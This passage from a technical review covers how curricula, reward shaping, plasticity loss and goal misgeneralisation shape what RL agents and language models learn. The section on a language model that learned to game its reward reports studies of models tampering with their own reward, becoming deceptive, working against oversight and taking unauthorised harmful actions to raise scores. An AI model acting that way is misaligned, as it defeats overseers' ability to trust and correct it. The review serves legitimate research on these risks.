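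These agents had some experience of the true colour signal before the tests. In Sokoban, 66% to 69% of the source tasks from the unfiltered programs were unsafe, so about a third left the colour unchanged. But Li and colleagues describe no final stage of training on the target task. Their procedure returns the policy from the last source task, so the results show what happens without that stage.

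A rough calculation shows why a third was not enough. Suppose a third of the episodes leave the colour alone, a third fix it to yellow and a third fix it to blue. The untouched episodes show a yellow box only a quarter of the time, so four out of five yellow boxes the agent sees come from episodes that fixed the colour. Pushing a yellow box then gives an average reward of (10 − 4 × 5) / 5 = −2.

An agent with memory could do better by watching the box for a few steps. An unpainted box stays yellow for three more steps only one time in 64, so a box that never changes is almost certainly painted. The history would then nearly reveal whether the box is painted, as Jiang and colleagues' condition requires, and the agent could learn one policy for painted boxes and another for unpainted ones. The networks that Li and colleagues used for Sokoban, as they describe them, have no memory.

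A handover would restore the right objective, but, like the agent that undervalued the bridge, a greedy agent could still get stuck. It would never push the box to discover that a yellow box now gives a reward of 10. In the fruit game, training on 90% apple levels leaves the agent valuing the apple at 2.7 and the banana at 1.0. On the target, the apple's value falls only towards 2.1, so the agent never tries the banana.

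An agent that keeps exploring can recover quickly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of −5, four pushes of a yellow box on the target raise the value of pushing above zero. Neither group ran a final stage on the target to test whether a network trained with PPO would explore enough.

Methods that stabilise training do not address the change in objective either. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies whether such methods help an agent keep adapting as its curriculum changes. In the fruit game, an agent that adapted perfectly to a curriculum with 90% apple levels would eat the apple.

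### Why potential-based bonuses survive hidden information

Potential-based shaping does not have this problem, because its bonuses telescope along every trajectory, regardless of what the agent can see. Suppose the potential in the fruit game is −0.1 for each room that remains, including the last one, and 0 when the episode ends. Without discounting, the bonuses in an eight-room level add up to 0.8 regardless of which fruit the agent eats and which is right. The banana policy then earns 3.8 and the apple policy 2.9, a difference of 0.9 as before.

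The same holds for any hidden parameter. For each value of θ, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the average change over θ is also the same for every policy. The potential may even depend on θ, as long as the agent cannot observe its bonuses. If it could, a potential that was higher in banana levels would reveal the right fruit during training, and the agent would learn to rely on a clue that was missing after training. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that earlier work had already extended potential-based shaping to partially observable tasks.

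This guarantee applies only to the distribution the agent trains on. If a designer adds the same bonuses to a curriculum with 90% apple levels, the apple policy still scores 1.7 higher. Shaping preserves the curriculum's ranking of policies, even if that ranking is wrong.

Hidden information can still make a potential misleading. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) considers potentials computed automatically from records of earlier behaviour by people or systems that may have known things the agent does not. Suppose the records of the fruit game come from players who knew which fruit was right. Those players earned 5.1 on average in the last room, where an agent without that knowledge can expect at most 3.0. If a side room offered a guaranteed reward of 4, the agent should go there, but a potential based on the records would draw it towards the fruit.

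The side room would remain the optimal choice under the shaped reward, so the bad potential could only slow learning or lead the agent to a worse policy in practice. A designer can reduce this risk by replacing the biased average with a bound on what a state could be worth. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) does this for tasks with continuous movement. In its experiments, agents with these potentials consistently did better than agents with no shaping and agents whose potentials ignored the hidden information.

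## Whether later training erases what earlier stages taught

Once training moves to the target task, the values a tabular Q-learner brings from earlier stages eventually stop affecting what it learns, provided that it keeps exploring and its learning rates are suitable. Most current agents use neural networks, for which no such guarantee holds in general. An agent may therefore finish its training on exactly the target task and still behave differently from one trained only on that task.

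### Why the proof does not cover networks

The proof relies on separate table entries, whereas a network's values share weights, so correcting one value can make another worse. Suppose that a network has a single weight w and gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w. The episode ends after the second state and there are no rewards, so both values should be zero. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update in the first state changes w by

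0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 0.08w

A network that starts with w = 0 is correct and stays correct. If an earlier stage left w at 1, thirty updates in the first state raise it to about 10. If the values were stored in a table instead, the second state's value would stay at 2 during these updates, and the first state's value would settle at 1.8. Updates in the second state would pull w back towards zero, so the outcome depends on how often training visits each state.

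Methods such as PPO adjust a policy in small steps, each meant to improve the return. Depending on where they start, they can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. "Quitting" is an example in the model of Vastola and colleagues.

A policy also explores less as it becomes more confident. Take the Sokoban agent that learned not to push the yellow box, and let p be the probability that it pushes. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average update to its preference for pushing is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in return. For an undecided agent, p(1 − p) is 0.25. If the curriculum has reduced p to 0.001, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so the agent at first learns the box's true worth about 250 times more slowly than an undecided agent would. It would eventually learn it, but training may end first.

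### Different early data, identical final data

In reinforcement learning, changing early training also changes the experience the agent collects later, so it is hard to tell whether a lasting effect comes from the network or from the data. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) therefore began with image classification, where the data do not depend on what the network does.

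The networks trained for 2,500 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Over the first 1,000 epochs, the alteration to their training data shrank steadily to nothing. For the last 1,500, every network trained on the full data with correct labels.

| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full data, correct labels | 0.17% | 14.8% |
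| Wrong labels, redrawn every epoch and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images at first, more added every epoch | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so they did about equally well on the training objective, but their accuracy on new photographs differed. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so a little more training would probably not have closed the gap.

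The growing dataset did the most harm, although its labels were correct throughout. Igl and colleagues reused images in the early epochs to keep the number of updates per epoch constant, so a lack of training can't explain the harm. This version is also the closest to a curriculum, but it started with fewer images rather than easier ones.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse the features (aspects of the input it responds to) that it has already learned. Features learned from a small sample may be good enough to fit the full dataset but work poorly on new photographs. If so, early training should do the most harm when it produces features that are useful but not ideal, because the network would have to replace useless ones.

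To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed amount of alteration, then for 800 epochs on the full data. They measured how useful the early features were by training only a new last layer on top of them. Networks whose early features gave about 30% accuracy later recovered almost completely, but final accuracy was markedly lower when the early features gave about 60%. The recovery from nearly useless features also makes it unlikely that early training had mainly left the networks less able to change.

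Curriculum designers choose source tasks that resemble the target task, so the features learned from those tasks may often be useful but not ideal. This is an extrapolation from results on photographs, where nobody had designed the early data to help with later training.

### Copying a policy into a fresh network

The damaged classifiers still gave correct answers on almost all the training images. Igl and colleagues trained new networks for 1,000 epochs to reproduce those answers, without using the true labels. The new networks were about as accurate on the test images as networks trained only on unaltered data. The harm was therefore in the damaged classifiers' internal features, and training on their answers did not pass it on.

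Their method for reinforcement learning, Iterated Relearning (ITER), applies the same idea repeatedly. While the current network continues to learn with PPO, a freshly initialised network trains on the same experience to match the current network's action probabilities and value estimates. The new network also learns from the reward, and the weight on imitation falls to zero by the end of the copying phase. The new network then replaces the old one.

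In Multiroom, an agent must cross one to four connected rooms, whose layout changes every episode. Over twelve random seeds, PPO with ITER earned higher returns than PPO alone, especially in layouts with more rooms. Igl and colleagues also tested ITER on six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had not seen. Averaged over the six games, ITER improved test scores both for PPO and for a stronger method designed to generalise well. In *Climber*, it raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, as in the photograph experiments, while in *BigFish* it raised both.

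These results are weaker evidence about early training than the classification experiments. Earlier work had found that training a new network to imitate an old one of the same design can improve accuracy even when the data never change, perhaps because the old network's graded outputs are easier to learn from than plain labels. The classification experiments avoided this explanation by copying only the old network's chosen label, but ITER copies its full probabilities.

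None of these agents followed a curriculum, either. Their data changed because a better policy reaches new states, which happens in all reinforcement learning. Early experience can therefore also harm an agent that trains on the target task from the beginning. Whether a curriculum makes this better or worse is a separate question.

Copying would also not repair every kind of damage. If an agent has learned to leave the yellow box alone, copying its policy would transfer the habit to the new network. Only the reward could then correct it, but the new agent would explore as little as the old one.

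### Networks that start warm

Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that early data can do harm even if they come from the same distribution as the later data. They compared classifiers trained on a full dataset from a random start with classifiers given a warm start, meaning that they were trained on a random half of the dataset first and then on all of it.

With the Adam optimiser, an 18-layer network reached 78.0% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from a random start and 74.4% from a warm start. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, they were almost equal at 93.6% and 93.5%. Even a few epochs on the half dataset reduced the final accuracy.

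Logistic regression, a much simpler model used for comparison, has no local optima to get stuck in, and its accuracy hardly depended on where training started (33.8% against 33.3%). This is consistent with the idea that the deeper networks reached different solutions because they started in different places.

Ash and Adams also looked for settings under which a warm start does no harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from scratch. The final weights in those runs had little correlation with the weights at the warm start, so later training had erased the effect of the first stage.

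Their own remedy, which kept more of the benefit, was to multiply every weight by a number such as 0.6 and add a little noise before each new round of training. Shrinking the weights makes a classifier less confident but mostly preserves its choices. In an experiment where data arrived 1,000 images at a time, networks treated this way were as accurate as networks that restarted from scratch every round and trained much faster.

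A curriculum has to preserve more than this because it often teaches something the agent could not learn from scratch. A randomly initialized image classifier always receives useful feedback, but a robot arm that has forgotten how to reach the peg may receive no reward.

### What research on plasticity has added

Researchers have since studied a broader problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things as training continues. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for it in agents trained with PPO. The agents collected jewels in small mazes over several rounds, each with 100 new mazes drawn from the same distribution.

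When new mazes replaced the old ones, agents that kept their weights did worse from round to round, even on the mazes they were training on. When new mazes were added to the old ones, which is closer to a curriculum that widens its range, these agents benefited somewhat from earlier rounds but did worse on unseen mazes than agents that restarted with new weights every round. Pulling the weights back towards their initial values, or continuously shrinking and perturbing them, reduced the problem in both settings, but resetting only the last layer did not.

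*AltNet* (2025), a paper on resetting networks during training, described the precise cause of plasticity loss as still unknown. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported that noisy observations increase plasticity loss and that it is greatest very early in training. In a curriculum, the agent spends this early period on its easiest source tasks.

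Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, focus on the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. With an optimiser such as Adam, if the weights grow to three times their original size, the same learning rate has about a third of the effect. The network then keeps its old features because its updates are too small to replace them. Raising the learning rate again during training let networks overwrite old features and improved performance on new inputs, both for growing datasets and in reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary, because large updates prevent fine adjustments. Restarting a Q-learner's learning-rate schedule at handover serves the same purpose of letting it overwrite old features.

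Exploration can matter as much as learning rates. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study robots whose policy computes an average action and adds random noise with standard deviation σ. PPO often reduces σ as it learns, and they prove that, under mild conditions, this makes the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the objective in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature rises a hundredfold, and the largest stable learning rate falls by about the same factor. With continuous actions, confidence therefore makes the updates too large for stable learning, whereas in Sokoban it made them too small.

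Their first test used a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about four million steps, but remedies that acted on the network's weights prevented this. Those remedies also happened to keep σ from shrinking. When Grieco and colleagues gave ordinary PPO the noise levels recorded under one of the remedies, it did about as well as that remedy, so exploration noise accounted for nearly all of the benefit on this benchmark.

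A second test resembles a handover to harder physics. Grieco and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach target positions, then locked one of its joints and continued training. Agents whose noise was reset to its original level adapted within 100 iterations and did far better than agents that continued with little noise. On a real arm, with 50 targets for each method, the average score was 0.045 after a reset and about −0.01 without one. The reset did not change the weights that determine the average action, so a designer could do the same at handover and lose little of what the curriculum has taught.

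Such remedies may not be enough when the earlier task interferes with the later one. *Reset & Distill* (2024) reports experiments in which robots learned one task after another and argues that whether an agent can learn a task may depend on the task before it. Three methods designed to preserve plasticity did not fully solve this problem.

### A language model that learned to game its reward

Early stages can also leave lasting habits in language models. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a curriculum to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues review the experiment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

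Denison and colleagues trained models on a curriculum of tasks whose rewards became progressively easier to game, then tested them on a held-out task where a model could tamper with its own reward. The models did so in less than 1% of trials, although training had never rewarded it. The researchers also retrained the models to behave properly and gave them training meant to make them harmless, but neither eliminated the tampering.

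Uuk and colleagues consider this weak evidence that such behaviour could arise in practice, because the training was artificial and the rates were low. The result also provides little evidence about the risk of curricula that only make a task easier, because the early tasks rewarded the models for gaming them and so already favoured a version of the behaviour that appeared in the test. Isolating the effect of the stages would require a comparison with the same tasks in random order.

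Later studies found that misbehaviour can spread even when training isn't divided into stages. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and those that learned to cheat also became deceptive and worked against oversight in other settings. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), using an open model and 103 coding problems. Misbehaviour on unrelated tests rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

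In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread in a much larger model that they trained on 80 exploitable environments. In simulated tests, the model took seriously harmful actions when these could raise its score, including unauthorised attacks that the version from before this training never carried out. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two open models learned some kinds of exploit from examples and then used other kinds. Without prompting, one did so in about 25% of cases and the other in fewer than 5%. Rewarding or demonstrating exploits is therefore enough to produce some spread, even without a curriculum.

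MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny confirmed this, although they cite another replication in which the instruction had no measurable benefit. They then tried to convey the same message at an earlier stage through about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

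After this stage, the model's answers were favourable to reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 (p = 0.008). The documents had already raised the score on one test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out (p = 0.016). The earlier stage thus changed the outcome of the same final training, in the opposite direction to the one intended. That stage consisted of documents, though, and a curriculum of easier tasks might not have such an effect.

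### When the early effects do disappear

In other experiments, later training reversed early lessons almost completely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes small learners that first acquired rules of conduct from humans and then trained in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. Networks that trained only on their new experience ended up breaking the rules at least 99.9% of the time. A network that also trained on all its old data broke them only about 12% of the time, and a second type of learner with access to its old data almost never broke them.

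Replaying old data keeps the early stage in the training distribution, so training never switches completely to the later stage. A designer can use replay to preserve an early lesson, but it also preserves mistakes. If the Sokoban curriculum had replayed episodes with painted boxes to the end, the agent would have kept receiving evidence that pushing a yellow box is a bad idea.

How much new data it takes to reverse an early lesson depends on whether the new data contradict it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose a crew for fictional trading voyages. They first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, with 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each set. They then trained both models on 8,192 examples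 in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

Baines and colleagues tested two models on cases where following the charter conflicted with maximising profit. The first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second maximised profit 92% of the time. The final training examples could not correct either preference because both fitted them perfectly. Similarly, the classifiers of Igl and colleagues had almost no training errors left to learn from.

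Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the correct answer contradicted what the model was first taught. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit 46% of the time. These supervised examples gave each model the right answer directly, whereas an agent learning from reward would first have to try the other choice.

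The early documents still affected what the first model said. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, it knew the charter about as well as before and was about as likely to claim it preferred following rules to making a profit. Baines and colleagues could detect the change when the model made choices, but not in ordinary conversation.

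## The coin at the end of the level

The trading-voyage examples that fitted both rules for choosing a crew could not correct either model. The same can happen in reinforcement learning when two policies earn the same return in training but would act differently elsewhere. If both are optimal, the training objective does not favor the intended one, even though nobody has changed it.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents learned from screen images with PPO, on computer-generated levels with many different layouts.

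When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places within reach, the agents still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. The agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them.

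"Go to the wall" and "go right" also lead to the same behavior in training. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. PPO's critic network learned a different substitute for the coin than the policy network did. It predicted the highest return just before the wall, and its predictions hardly depended on whether a coin was visible.

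### Why a safe bonus cannot break the tie

Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so two policies with equal scores before shaping still have equal scores afterwards. Suppose a level takes 50 steps and the potential is minus the number of steps to the coin. Without discounting, a policy that fetches the coin gets 10 for the coin and 50 in bonuses, and so does a policy that runs to the end. Basing the potential on the coin does not distinguish the two policies, because the distance to the coin is also the distance to the end in every training level.

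An unsafe bonus would not separate the coin policy from the end policy either. It can break some ties: on the four-by-four grid, a small extra reward for entering one cell would favour those of the 20 shortest routes that cross it. But these two policies make the same moves in every training level, so they collect the same reward under any reward function. Shaping may still affect which of the two a network learns, because it changes the learning signal, but the designer could not tell from the training returns which one the network had learned.

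### Adding levels that separate the two goals

A curriculum can break the tie by including levels in which the two policies would move differently. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in 2% of levels, and the end policy misses it in half of those. The end policy then averages 9.9 and the coin policy 10. The coin policy is now strictly better, although the reward rule hasn't changed.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicates the experiment, reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

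Other tasks need more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

These extra levels matter only if the designer wants the agent to do well on them. If the target task had only levels with the coin at the end, both policies would solve it. The problem arises when the target task includes situations that training leaves out, as with the start states that a curriculum never visits.

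### Letting regret find the levels

A designer who knows that the agent may confuse the coin with the end of the level can move the coin, but often nobody knows in advance which substitute goal an agent will learn. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose using regret to find the levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute. A mouse that runs to the corner has zero regret on levels where the cheese is there, but high regret on levels where it is elsewhere.

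They first prove that ordinary training can fail to correct the problem. Let α be the share of separating levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. The corner policy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the separating ones, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the corner policy. With one separating level in 1,000, that policy loses at most 0.001 on average in training. If every level separates the goals after training, it can lose 1,000 times as much. The theorem shows only that training may stop at such a policy, and a learner may still find the intended one.

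Their second theorem concerns minimax regret, which scores each policy by its highest expected regret over all distributions of levels. When the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible score is zero. A policy that scores within ε of zero has an expected regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the one it meets after training. The corner policy's regret can be close to 1 on a separating level, so its score can also be close to 1, however rare such levels are.

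The guarantee requires a way to generate separating levels and a reward that is correct on them. It is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything relevant, as in the fruit game, where a regret-based curriculum did harm.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze, varying the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The last column gives the approximate share at which random sampling began to produce the intended behaviour.

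| Maze | Usual training level | Separating level | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, which requires keys. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

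The regret-based curricula were Robust PLR, the program from the fruit game, and ACCEL, which also makes random edits to its stored levels. Each ran with two measures of regret. One was the gap between the agent's current average return on a level and the best return it had achieved there. The other replaced that best achieved return with the best possible return, which can be computed exactly in a small maze but seldom elsewhere.

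In most cases, the programs selected separating levels far more often than those levels occurred in the original distribution. When separating levels made up 1% of Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that went to the cheese, while random sampling did not. ACCEL with exact regret worked well in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was a separating level. Robust PLR with estimated regret was the least reliable of the four combinations. In Cheese on a Dish, training much longer with random sampling helped only slightly.

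The curricula failed when separating levels were too rare for the program to find. Robust PLR can replay a level only after drawing it at random, and the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained no separating levels.

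Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. Suppose the best policy opens all three chests in a separating level, but the agent spends so long on keys that it opens only one every time. Its best return so far then equals its average return, so its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is 2 without discounting. The program therefore passes over the level that the agent most needs. Editing levels seems to have made this worse, since it let ACCEL follow the misleading estimates further than Robust PLR could.

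### Ties that earlier training breaks

If no training level separates two goals, which one the agent pursues depends on the learner and its history. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents that also learned from images of mazes usually generalised by shape instead. The reward did not specify which feature mattered in either case.

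Brown and Young also tested how the order of training affects such choices. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave another 96 agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

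The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about what was new. For instance, an agent that already heads for crosses will reach a black cross and earn the full reward without learning anything about black, so training has little left to correct. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

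The first stage rewarded a different object, so these sequences are not strict curricula, which keep the reward rule fixed. But a strict curriculum could have a similar effect. A designer might start CoinRun agents on short levels with the coin at the end, because those are easiest, and introduce other positions later. The agents might then learn to run right first and be slow to learn anything about the coin. Starting with the coin in many positions could teach them to fetch it, and later training with the coin at the end would do little to change that.

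Potential-based shaping preserves the whole set of optimal policies, including any unintended ones. This is an advantage only when the objective singles out the intended behaviour. When it does not, a curriculum can help because it can change the outcome, though it can also lead the agent to the wrong goal.

### Variety and the strategies that spread

The CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, and this variety did not prevent the mistake. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that helps explain why. Let s be 1 for an attempt that shows some trait and 0 for one that does not, and let ω be the attempt's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of the two:

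ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. Suppose an update raises the share of an agent's attempts that reach the coin from 20% to 30%. Those attempts become 1.5 times as likely, so the covariance between reaching the coin and an attempt's relative likelihood after the update is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1. When the coin is at the end of the level, the same attempts also reach the end, so the share that reach the end rises by 0.1 too. Training on more layouts does not change this unless some of them place the coin elsewhere.

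Even many cases that separate the intended strategy from the unintended one may not be enough if the unintended one is easier to learn. Soubki and colleagues trained small language models on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a hint from a user, and the models were rewarded only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in testing. Copying hints that are right only half the time loses the reward on half the questions, but copying a letter is presumably much easier for such small models than working out the sum.

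Variety can also favour one strategy over another by changing how much practice each gets. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a blog post on the same subject, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

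This might happen because a trick that works in only one environment gets less practice when there are more environments. If 10,000 training attempts are split evenly across ten environments, the trick can be practiced in at most 1,000 of them. If they are split across 1,000 environments, it can be practiced in at most ten. A strategy that carries over between environments can benefit from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

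*Physics of RL* analyzes a version of this competition in a toy model. An agent can achieve a perfect score in every environment either with skills specific to that environment or by reward-seeking, so both strategies eventually score equally well. Which one takes over depends on how good each is at first, how quickly it improves and how well it transfers between environments. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well, it comes to dominate given enough different environments, even if it was rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes.

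The model trains on all environments in parallel, but the post reports that a curriculum of increasing difficulty seemed to lead to qualitatively the same conclusions. Some of the model's other assumptions are unrealistic, such as that practicing one strategy never improves the other. A strategy that transfers well also isn't necessarily harmful, and a commenter on the post gives arithmetic as an example.

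Minimax regret removed the habit of running to the corner, but it would not remove reward-seeking in the same way. A regret-based curriculum selects levels where the agent earns less reward than it could, and a skilled reward-seeker has few such levels. It earns as much as a model that simply does the task when the reward is correct, and it may earn more when the reward is wrong.

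## Ordering reasoning problems for language models

Language models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums, logic puzzles and coding tasks. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many training programs choose problems by how often the model currently solves them, much as regret-based curricula choose levels. This changes the mix of problems but not how answers are checked.

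Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives the standard objective as the average of p over the problem set, usually with equal weight on every problem. The model can read each problem, as with observable start states. One policy could therefore be optimal for any weighting of the problems, but real models fall short of such a policy.

### How GRPO compares answers

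Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and the checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no gradient.

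A model may be able to solve a problem even if every answer in a group is wrong. A model that solves a problem one time in ten gets eight wrong answers in a row 43% of the time. With 16 answers, this falls to 19%.

According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the absolute values of the advantages in a group of G answers add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that are correct. For eight answers, the total is 8 when half are correct, 5.3 when one is correct and 0 when none are. The paper also cites a proof by Bae and colleagues that, with 0-or-1 rewards, the guaranteed improvement from an update grows with p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. This is the usual argument for training on problems that the model solves about half the time.

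### The average that GRPO maximises

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even without a curriculum. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) compares training rules by the weight they put on ∇p, the direction that most increases p, the model's probability of solving a problem. Maximising the plain average of p gives every problem a weight of 1, while GRPO gives each problem a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is large for problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

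*DisCO* (2025) instead derives a weight of √(p(1 − p)), which is small for those same problems, and calls the result a difficulty bias. The two results agree because the weights multiply different quantities. *DisCO*'s weight multiplies the direction that favours correct answers minus the direction that favours wrong ones. Since ∇p equals p(1 − p) times that difference, weighting the difference by √(p(1 − p)) is the same as weighting ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)).

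The weight also reveals the objective. The function whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 arcsin √p. With large groups and small enough updates, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over problems. This function rises with p, so a model with the highest possible p on every problem maximises both averages. But the two can disagree when a model has to trade one type of problem against another:

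| | Type 1 solved | Type 2 solved | Average success | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.77 |
| Model B | 100% | 18% | 59% | 2.01 |

Model A solves more problems, but GRPO's objective favours model B.

Leaving out the division restores the plain average. *DisCO* still finds a difficulty bias in that version because the contrast has a weight of p(1 − p), but maximizing the average success rate requires exactly this weight. A designer may want something other than the average, and *DisCO* argues that a model should keep improving on a problem it solves 90% of the time. When its experiment removed the weight on the contrast, the model soon had more problems it always solved and fewer it never solved.

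### Choosing problems by difficulty

Some training methods, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, have the model answer each problem several times, discard the problems whose answers all got the same score, and draw more to fill the batch. The discarded problems would have contributed nothing to the gradient, so on average the filter changes the size of the update but not its direction. If it discards half the problems, the average gradient doubles.

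Choosing problems before the model answers them changes the objective, but it saves computation, so many methods now do it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists programs that predict difficulty from a problem's past rewards, a running statistical estimate or a small second model. One program estimates each problem's value once and never updates it.

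These predictions can go out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a program that selects problems based on their history and then rechecks them. Most of the problems that were selected but failed the recheck were relatively easy, so their history had made them look more useful than they were. The opposite error, skipping a problem because the model used to fail it, can last longer because the model produces no new answers that could correct the record. *Reinforce-Ada* warns that a model never learns to solve hard problems that training systematically discards.

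As an example of the changed objective, suppose the target task has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The program samples each type in proportion to p(1 − p), and the model maximises its average success on the problems it receives. The last column shows what would happen if the model lost some skill on easy problems but improved on medium ones.

| Problems | Solved now | Share of target | Share of training | Solved after the trade |
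|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 33% | 15% | 80% |
| Medium | 50% | 33% | 79% | 60% |
| Hard | 2% | 33% | 6% | 2% |

The trade lowers average success on the target from 49% to 47% but raises it on the training mix from 54% to 59%, so training on the mix produces the trade.

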